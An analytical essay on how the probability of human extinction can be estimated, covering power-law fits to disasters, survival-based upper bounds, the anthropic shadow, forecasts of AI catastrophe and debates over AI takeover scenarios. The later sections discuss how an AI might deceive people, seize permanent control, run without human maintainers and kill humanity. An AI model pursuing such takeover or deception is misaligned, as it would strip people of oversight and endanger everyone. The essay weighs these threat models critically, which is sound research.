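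For war, they set a at 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. About 1 war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the very largest wars, and again that such a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of ending in extinction. These assumptions give a 5 in 10 million chance of extinction per year.

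The formula behind the attack estimate covers only attacks that kill at least one person. The estimate assumes one such attack a year, but only about two of the biological attacks recorded in four decades killed anyone. Using that rate would cut the estimate roughly twentyfold. The example of a large attack also counts casualties, which include the injured. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands but killed only about a dozen, so a curve fitted to casualties would overstate deaths.

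For the upper end of the curve, Millett and Snyder-Beattie replaced the formula's result with a 10% chance that an attack that kills 5 billion people would also kill the rest. With the 2017 population of about 7.5 billion and an a of 0.5, the formula gives a chance of more than 80%. The 10% is an improvement, since billions of people would still be alive after such an attack. But it doesn't come from any data, and Rodriguez's judgements about comparable losses suggest that it is probably too high.

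### Mass deaths and lost species

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates a probability for a new case. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses one reference class of events that killed a large share of humanity and another of extinctions of other species.

For the first, Steinhardt, who researches AI, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in under a decade, and 11 of those have happened since 1500, or about two a century. Among these larger events, the chance of a given death rate is roughly inversely proportional to that rate, so a is close to 1. Steinhardt therefore estimates that an event that kills 10% happens once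 every five centuries, which gives a chance of about 5% in the next 25 years.

That is a modest extrapolation, although the estimate for 10% amounts to about one event since 1500. The pattern already fails for smaller events. Events that kill 0.1% should be ten times as common as those that kill 1%, but the lists contain only about four times as many. Steinhardt suggests that historians may have missed some of the smaller events, or that the true curve may not be a power law. The rate also seems to change over time. He counts nine famines of this kind in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second.

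Steinhardt doesn't extend the curve to 100% of people dying. If we do, it implies one extinction every 5,000 years, or about a 2% chance per century, which is 20 times the 0.1% that Ord and Thorstad accept as a ceiling for natural risks.

Steinhardt's other reference class gives much lower numbers. In the fossil record, a species has roughly a one in a million chance of going extinct each year, and two to ten times that during the pulses when extinctions cluster. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammal species disappeared, including nearly all the large ones. Steinhardt follows a review that concluded humans caused most of these losses by hunting and disrupting habitats, and that a changing climate added to them.

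| Reference class | Implied chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity, extended to 100% | 2% |
| Mammal species, 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | 0.1% |
| All species, long-run average | 0.01% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 200, and it isn't clear which is the better comparison. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than almost any species in the fossil record, which suggests a lower figure, but no species in that record could build nuclear weapons. The mammals in the middle row had met a new competitor that hunted in groups, used tools and could live on other food when its prey became scarce. Those features explain why the mammals died out, and are more informative than the 0.1% figure.

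### Why the curve may fail near 100%

The last two rows of the table of Pareto probabilities are almost the same. If a is 0.5, the formula implies that 95% of the disasters that kill at least 90% of humanity kill everyone, and even if a is 2, the share is 81%. The shares are this high because the formula measures a disaster by the number of dead, and 100% is only a ninth more than 90%. But a disaster that killed 90% of 8.3 billion people would leave 830 million alive, and that number would have to be cut by 90% nine more times before no one was left. The formula doesn't account for that difference, so it can't be a good guide to extinction, however well it fits wars that killed 1% or 2% of humanity.

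Cirillo and Taleb's adjustment for the limited population partly deals with this. They stretch the scale near the top before fitting the curve. If r is the share of humanity killed and the smallest event counted is tiny, they fit the power law to approximately

z = −ln(1 − r)

For small disasters z is almost equal to r, so almost nothing changes. A loss of 90% gives a z of 2.3, and each further tenfold cut in the number of survivors adds another 2.3. Killing all but one of 8.3 billion people gives a z of about 23. If a is 0.5, a disaster that kills at least 1% of humanity has a 10% chance of leaving at most one person alive on the ordinary scale, but a 2% chance on the z scale. If a is 1, the chance falls from 1% to 0.04%.

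This scale is more sensible because it at least counts survivors. But z reaches infinity when r reaches 100%, so the method gives the death of everyone a probability of exactly zero, whatever the data. Cirillo and Taleb chose the formula because it turns a limited quantity into an unlimited one, which allows their statistical methods to work. Nobody has observed whether the tenth cut is easier or harder than the second.

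Even if a single power law held all the way up to extinction, there are too few large disasters to estimate its slope, a, precisely. The standard error of a, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is about a divided by the square root of the number of events. For Steinhardt's 11 fast disasters since 1500, the standard error is 0.3 when a is 1, so two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.4 to 1.6. At 0.4, a disaster that kills 1% of humanity has a 16% chance of killing everyone. At 1.6, the chance is 0.06%, about 250 times lower. This range wrongly assumes that the death tolls are accurate and that the events are independent.

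Extrapolating from past disasters could overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction if larger disasters kill people in different ways. Most large disasters killed people through war, hunger or contagion, which hit hardest where people live close together or depend on the same supplies. The last scattered groups would be harder to kill in these ways, so the probability of a disaster may drop steeply once the share of people killed passes 90%. On the other hand, a new kind of threat might produce enormous disasters without producing many medium-sized ones. Statisticians sometimes call such outliers dragon kings. A large asteroid impact is an example, since the sizes of wars and plagues can't be used to estimate how often one happens.

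### Does AI belong to any reference class?

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of those in Steinhardt's lists, so there is no record of such disasters to extrapolate from. Steinhardt instead compares AI with the causes of past disasters. Most of the disasters he lists began on a large scale, spread by copying themselves, as diseases do, or came from humans acting together. AI systems can copy themselves and might learn to coordinate in larger groups than people can. Steinhardt also notes that many new technologies have arrived without causing a catastrophe, which is some evidence that AI won't cause one either. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 5% comes from counting past events, while the extra 10 points rest on his judgement of how closely AI resembles the causes of past disasters.

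Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise claims about AI, think judgements of this kind shouldn't guide governments. In 2026 they reissued their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, had become so prominent in public debate. They describe three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

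A forecaster could argue from past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no such set of cases, or reference class, is perfect, and that some are only less imperfect than others. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on the data it chooses. Political events, such as a country leaving the euro, are harder to forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far harder still. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents have all served as comparisons, but none of them shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

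Alternatively, the forecaster could deduce the probability from a trusted model. This works for asteroids, because their orbits follow known physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, so the forecaster has to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. A government that restricts people, for instance by stopping companies from releasing their models openly, owes them a justification that anyone who disagrees can examine.

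They are right that no validated method supports a figure like Hubinger's 10%. But the same argument counts against an estimate of 0.01%, and a government that decides to do nothing is also acting on some belief about the risk. They also dismiss past cases too broadly. The lost mammals are at least relevant to what a more capable competitor can do to a species once it arrives, though they aren't evidence about whether superintelligent AI is coming.

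### Forecasts of smaller losses

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and test predictions. The panel forecasts harms of several sizes, and some of its forecasts can be scored within the forecasters' lifetimes. In May and June 2026, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%.

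The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of four leading models' forecasts. According to the project's page, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the forecasts update weekly. The table compares AIRO's figures from September 10, 2026, with the experts' medians for catastrophes that kill about a tenth of humanity or more.

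| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

None of these is a forecast of extinction. All of them would count a disaster that left 7 billion people alive.

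The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe for 2050 range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Models that read the web may also have read the human forecasts, so agreement between models and humans would be weak confirmation of either. Models have a good record on ordinary questions. The institute reports that one model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a statistically significant margin. But those questions are answered within a short time, and nobody has scored a forecast about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them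 about a year earlier.

### Can small losses calibrate the largest?

The economics writer Tim Harford, discussing AIRO in the Financial Times in September 2026, argued that we can observe smaller losses and might well learn about larger risks from them. This works only if the small and large losses come from the same process, and the experts' answers suggest that they don't think this is the case.

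A 62% chance of at least one event by 2050 corresponds to an expected number of about one. Killing a tenth of humanity means 830 million deaths, about 17 million times the 50 deaths in the smaller question. If AI disasters became rarer with size as slowly as chemical and biological attacks do, with an a of 0.5, only about 1 in 4,000 of them would be that large, and the chance of one by 2050 would be about 0.02%. The median expert gave 2%, roughly 80 times as much. To match both answers, a would have to be about 0.23, which implies a far heavier tail than anyone has found for wars or epidemics.

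The experts may think that a giant AI catastrophe would come from systems unlike those behind the small ones, in which case the small ones are weak evidence about it. They may also have given 2% because a tiny number felt too confident. The comparison is rough because the medians could come from different people and the smaller event might involve huge costs but no deaths.

The median expert also gives an event of the smaller kind, if one ever happens, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Combined with the 62%, that makes about 16%, so the experts already expect a quiet period until then, which limits what the next few years can teach us. If an event does happen, it could even lower the chance of a larger one. Some panel members expected warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A power law can't account for this effect, since it assumes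 that one disaster doesn't change the odds of the next.

Thresholds also differ in what they count. One level on AIRO's scale for AI incidents is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. A cyberattack could reach that level without killing anyone, and predicting it correctly would show skill at forecasting expensive cyberattacks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for 18 of those risks. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose threshold was 830 million deaths. The top grade on MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* covers everything from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence, and $100 billion of economic damage is also enough.

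The best data on the last step, from catastrophe to extinction, come from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about both outcomes. According to Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were about 2.1% and 0.4%. Dividing the second median by the first implies that a quarter of AI catastrophes would kill everyone according to the experts, and a little under a fifth according to the superforecasters.

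Those fractions are much higher than one would expect from Rodriguez's judgement about collapse, perhaps because the forecasters had in mind an AI system that hunts survivors. If so, the fractions depend on such a system's goals and abilities, and counting cyberattacks or accidents with 50 deaths would not measure those.

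## How much does humanity's survival so far prove?

The sizes of past disasters don't give a reliable probability of extinction. But *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would have been very unlikely if the yearly risk of extinction had been high.

### A ceiling from 200,000 years

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it u. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − u, and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − u) multiplied by itself T times. When u is small, that is very close to

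P(surviving T years) = exp(−uT)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 485 million, so we can reject a risk that high. If the yearly risk were 1 in a million, the chance would be 82%, and if it were 1 in 10 million, the chance would be 98%. Our survival hardly helps us choose between those two lower risks, so it sets an upper limit on the risk without giving an estimate of it.

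The height of the ceiling depends on how much luck we are willing to assume and on when we start counting.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
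| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.11% per century, close to the limit on natural risks that Ord and Thorstad both accept. The lower figure in the bottom row is based on the survival of the genus *Homo* over 2 million years, during which several of its species died out. A group of species is harder to wipe out than a single one, so the top row is safer to apply to ourselves.

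Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year against extinction rates for species whose survival was not needed for anyone to make the calculation. Fossils suggest that mammals go extinct at a rate of up to 1.8 per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 for each species. The typical hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The mammal and hominin rates are both well below the ceiling, as is the frequency of mass extinctions, about one every 30 million years.

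Even surviving a dozen disasters puts only a loose limit on how likely the next one is to kill everyone. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, so humans have probably lived through about twelve. If each had had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 1 in 4,000. But at the usual 95% standard, surviving twelve is still compatible with an extinction chance of up to 22% per eruption.

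### Why new threats escape the ceiling

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction. Those species had also survived for a long time, and an upper limit on their extinction risk based on that record would not have accounted for a competitor they had not yet met.

We face the same difficulty with any technology that is much younger than our species. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons for complications they have never seen. If something has not happened in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. The 3 comes from setting the survival formula, exp(−un), equal to 5%, which gives un = ln 20, or about 3.

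Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 67,000 on the yearly risk of extinction. The 81 years since the first nuclear attacks give a limit of 3.7%. A yearly risk that high would leave humanity with only about a 2% chance of surviving another century, yet we can't exclude it at the 95% level based on our survival since 1945. For a technology that is four years old, the record is too short to use the rule, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 53% a year.

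The longer record can't fill the gap, because it limits only the average risk over the whole period. A risk of zero until 1945 and 3.7% a year since then averages 1 in 67,000 a year over 200,000 years, which equals the upper limit for natural risks.

The 3.7% upper limit isn't a sensible estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper 95% limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when later decisions rely on it. If we start from ignorance, the estimate depends on how we represent that ignorance. Treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely beforehand, 81 years without an extinction give an average estimate of about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.6%. The paper recommends using whatever else is known about the event, which for nuclear war means evidence about targets, smoke and harvests. With only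 81 years to count, the estimate has to rest mostly on that evidence.

Humanity has not yet lived alongside the future AI systems that worry Coxon and Hubinger, so its survival so far puts no upper limit on the danger those systems would pose. This is not evidence that the danger is high, either.

Some threats are partly old and partly new. For example, modern travel could make a natural disease more dangerous than it would have been to our ancestors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if we use the lowest ceiling in the table. Humanity's survival so far doesn't rule out such an increase, but anyone who believes in it has to explain what caused it.

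### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think humanity's long survival is much weaker evidence than it looks, because people can never find the extinction of their own species in the historical record. Manheim raised this observation selection effect about pandemics. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) observed that even if cosmic disasters were very frequent, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had escaped them. According to the paper, our survival alone can't rule out that disasters typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years and that the Earth has been extremely lucky.

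*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to disasters that humanity might survive, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. In one example, the chance of an eruption in some period is 50%, and the chance that humans survive one is 10%. Imagine 2,000 planets like ours. There is no eruption on 1,000 of them, and everyone lives. The other 1,000 have an eruption, and people survive on 100. Of the 1,100 planets that still have inhabitants, only 100, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

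If humanity is less likely to survive an eruption, fewer survivors will have one in their past, and their history will understate the probability of an eruption by a larger factor. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates, based on history, of how likely an event is if it would certainly kill everyone.

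In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts the figure of 5.5 but denies that survivors should use it to correct their estimates. They don't know P and have to infer it from what happened on their planet. Suppose a million planets are dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and another million are quiet, with a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds, humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, the numbers look like this.

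| | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |
| Share of inhabited planets with exactly one | 39% | 10% |

Suppose the inhabitants of one planet discover that it has had exactly one eruption. When they count both the eruption and their survival, as in the third row, the odds are about 72 to 1 that their planet is quiet. They should estimate the chance of an eruption at around 1 in 11, the frequency they observed. If they took their survival for granted and used only the bottom row, the eruption would be about four times as likely on a dangerous planet, and they would suspect that they had been lucky. They would be ignoring that survival was about 280 times as likely on a quiet planet.

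Thomas compares this to flipping a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. Once we know how many heads came up, the dog's silence is no further evidence about whether the coin is fair. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, made a similar argument about a planet where catastrophes could change the colour of the sky. Across many simulated histories, observers who still have a blue sky would on average see fewer catastrophes than the true rate predicts, but the colour gives them no information beyond what is in their historical record.

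The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. One reason to refuse is that the universe may be very large. If it contained enough planets, some people would survive to observe their own survival even if every planet were dangerous. Thomas replies by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars that faces no risk of extinction. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything relevant that she knows, and it is hard to see why merely being Jack rather than Jill should change his view of how rare eruptions are.

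Thomas has the better argument, because this particular planet has survived, and a high risk would have made that unlikely. He admits that his argument depends on the contested question of how to reason about chances when the outcome affects how many people exist.

### How much could the shadow hide?

For natural risks, the dispute makes little difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the possibility that humans needed time to become able to study their own past. In their simplest model, this ability arises by chance at a constant rate, and the selection effect raises the ceilings on the risk by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at worst. Humans have a long record of survival, but if the risk of extinction were very high, the few species that lived long enough to study their past would mostly be those that became able to do so unusually early, so their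 records would be short.

The selection effect becomes severe only if it is practically impossible for observers to appear early, for instance if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this condition implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of these developments seems far from fixed.

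Another way round the problem is to use evidence that our survival doesn't depend on. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that if disasters regularly sterilised large regions of space, most civilisations would arise on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years in any one place. They add that this limit doesn't generally cover disasters that depend on human technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

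The shadow also does little to explain away the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because it hides only wars that would have left no survivors. If a nuclear war had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the correction proposed by Ćirković and colleagues would raise an estimated 10% chance of war to about 10.1%. The correction would be large only if a nuclear war were very likely to kill everyone, so anyone who uses the shadow to dismiss decades without nuclear war is assuming the claim they need to support.

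### What near misses add

A record with no disasters can still include close calls. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues multiply his odds by an assumed 0.1% chance that such a war would cause extinction. Even his lower figure gives a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

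1962 was an exceptional year. If all the danger since 1945 had come in that year, the average over 81 years would be about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the cautious ceiling but above the lowest one. More importantly, the estimate multiplies two numbers with very different support. Kennedy was close to the decisions and had some basis for judging whether a war would start. The 0.1% is an assumption about whether that war would cause extinction, and the crisis provides no evidence about it. If the true figure were 0.001%, the missiles would have come just as close to being launched, but the risk of extinction would have been a hundred times lower.

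In the formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, p = c × g × e, a narrowly avoided launch is evidence only about c, the chance that a catastrophe starts. Even as evidence about c, near misses have to be weighed against the fact that none of them became a nuclear war. Suppose historians identified ten crises and claimed that each had a one-in-three chance of becoming one. If the crises were independent, the chance of getting through all ten would be less than 2%. Either humanity was very lucky, or most of the crises were less dangerous than they seemed, perhaps because the people involved were more reluctant to fire than anyone could tell at the time. A longer list of close calls shows more opportunities for war, but also makes it harder to believe that each one almost led to war.

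A near miss at the endgame, when the last survivors die, would be more relevant to extinction. The best candidate is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues call it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, since it could conceivably have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later evidence makes this doubtful. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population crash around that time. They caution that a short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery is still possible. If humanity did fall to about 1,000 people, roughly the top of Rodriguez's range for a minimum viable population, its recovery would be evidence about how few survivors are enough, as well as about how close a volcano can come to killing everyone.

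## How complete are the proposed chains from AI to extinction, and must they be complete?

Humanity's survival for 200,000 years puts no upper limit on the danger from AI systems that nobody has built yet, so anyone who claims these systems will cause human extinction needs another argument. The most direct argument would be a complete causal chain from AI to extinction. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon looked for one in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

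### The hypothesis that RAND's team tried to refute

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says his team began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team set aside disasters that would leave survivors, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

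*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Research on nuclear winter hasn't convincingly shown how it could kill everyone, either.

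Pathogens worried the RAND researchers more. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule them out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find another way to kill them. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

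The team thought that only geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might refute their hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, even the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, and Vermeer writes that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Even people on remote islands or with stores of food would not survive for long. To cause this, an AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a vast scale without inspectors noticing, and the team admitted that it was unclear how AI might help do so.

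Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and fail to notice, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is necessary because, if an attack killed most people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI could not pursue the survivors.

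The team's positive finding is stronger than its negative ones, because one workable scenario would be enough to show that extinction is possible, while ruling it out would require examining every route. They examined three, and noted that a capable adversary might combine them, so no single method would have to kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out extinction threats, but thought that they probably should. That understates their result, since they called geoengineering "a true extinction threat".

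### Killing everyone after taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that RAND tested the wrong step. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, about one in 8,000, and this was enough to make the country surrender. An AI could take over in a similar way, helped by propaganda and hired workers. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

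The German occupation of the Netherlands is a better precedent for losing control than for extinction, because nearly all of the country's 9 million people survived the war. But it also shows how much easier control makes mass killing. The occupiers registered the country's roughly 140,000 Jews with the help of Dutch officials, and murdered about three-quarters of them. Many of the others survived in hiding, and the killing ended because other countries defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world and began killing people, no outside army would exist to stop it.

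The length of time considered also matters, because a small yearly risk adds up. If an AI in control had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, the chance would be about 1% over a decade but 63% over a thousand years. This supports the claim that extinction would probably follow a permanent loss of control, but gives very little support to a claim about 2030 or 2036. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If that chance kept falling the longer the AI left people alive, the total could stay low forever.

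A commenter objected that the Observatory had moved the goalposts, since losing control doesn't make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The Observatory answered that a ruler could order one part of a population to kill the rest. That is a fair reply to RAND, which assumed in its calculations that survivors are free to flee and hide. But the Observatory must still show that an AI will gain permanent control and that it will then want everyone dead or not care if they die. It concedes that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

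### Five answers to "But how?"

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, offer stories instead of calculations. They wrote the paper because people who hear that AI might kill everyone keep asking how. They sort the stories by whether the deaths come from an intent to kill and, if so, whose.

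| Source of the intent to kill | What happens | Who dies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines outcompete people for land and income, and farming stops being profitable | Most of the remaining humans |
| States | Automated defences turn border conflicts into a world war | Almost all humans |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen | Most humans |
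| Individuals | A small group uses simulations to plan an attack | Most or all humans |
| AI | AI systems take over, build an economy that needs no people, and use living things as raw material | By implication, everyone |

Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, so their stories don't have to reach extinction, and only the one about AI's own intent clearly does. The others stop before the last survivors would die. Someone could extend the story about farmland to extinction, since people can't eat if machines have taken all the land, but would have to explain why no one survives by growing food on an island that machines have no use for.

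Critch and Tsimerman point out that the five categories cover every possible case, but that isn't evidence that any of them is likely. Any technology's possible routes to extinction could be sorted into the same five categories, even if none were plausible. The stories do show that extinction need not involve a hostile AI. Vermeer's team thought extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it, but they reached that conclusion by studying three kinds of attack, not cases such as an economy that gradually stops feeding people.

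### Checkpoints before AI could do without people

The steps from AI to extinction would take time, and some critics expect people to notice them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, assumes for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligent AI, then lists what else would have to change before it could kill everyone. AI depends on people to mine metals, ship goods, build power plants and chip factories, and lay internet cables. A superintelligence could treat us as superfluous only if all of that ran without people. People could see the danger growing and intervene at each major step towards such an economy, or if governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

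The full-automation checkpoint matches RAND's requirement that an AI be able to survive without people to maintain it, and it is the best reason in the essay to doubt extinction within a few years. An AI that wasn't trying to survive could attack sooner, but it would stop working when the power failed. Scattered survivors would then be safe from it, unless the attack had already made the Earth uninhabitable.

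Richards and colleagues go further and say that a superintelligence would presumably preserve humanity because it needs us. But it would need only some of us, and only until machines could do the work. They also say that we will know in advance when extinction becomes a more credible concern. That requires people to recognise a checkpoint, agree about it and still be able to act. Soares doubts this, and told CNN that once robots can build factories that make more robots, "at some point you silently cross the point of no return" (Scripps News). In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI's own intent, the AI systems already govern people when they build their self-sufficient economy, and the people don't notice.

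The checkpoints can still help decide between these views because outside observers can see several of them. Anyone who predicts extinction by 2030 should also predict either a largely automated industrial economy by then or an attack that leaves no survivors to hunt down. CNN noted in September 2026 that Elon Musk's company had repeatedly failed to bring its humanoid robots to consumers on schedule.

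### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares think asking for a complete chain is a mistake. A beginner who plays chess against a top computer program can confidently predict losing, even without being able to predict the program's moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as the program does. They argue that we can likewise predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even if we don't know how it would do so.

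The argument is sound for chess, and chess ratings explain why. In the Elo system, a player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, depends only on the difference D between the player's rating and the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%. The best human rating ever is 2,882, while the best programs are rated around 3,600. The programs' ratings come mostly from games against each other, so the comparison is rough, but nobody doubts that the best programs would beat the best humans.

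These predictions are based on a huge number of finished games in which the rules never change, both sides start with equal forces, and everyone agrees on who won. No such record exists for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Researchers can measure how well an AI system writes software or persuades people, but nobody knows how to convert those measurements into a chance of winning a struggle for control of the world.

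The starting position matters as well. In 2020 the chess grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, then one of the strongest programs, 5 to 1 when it began each game without a knight. Programs trained for such handicaps have since done much better against grandmasters, so a large enough gap in skill can make up for a missing piece. But whether it does depends on the size of both the gap and the handicap, and an AI that starts with no factories or maintainers of its own has a large handicap. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, extra skill doesn't help at all against someone who already plays perfectly.

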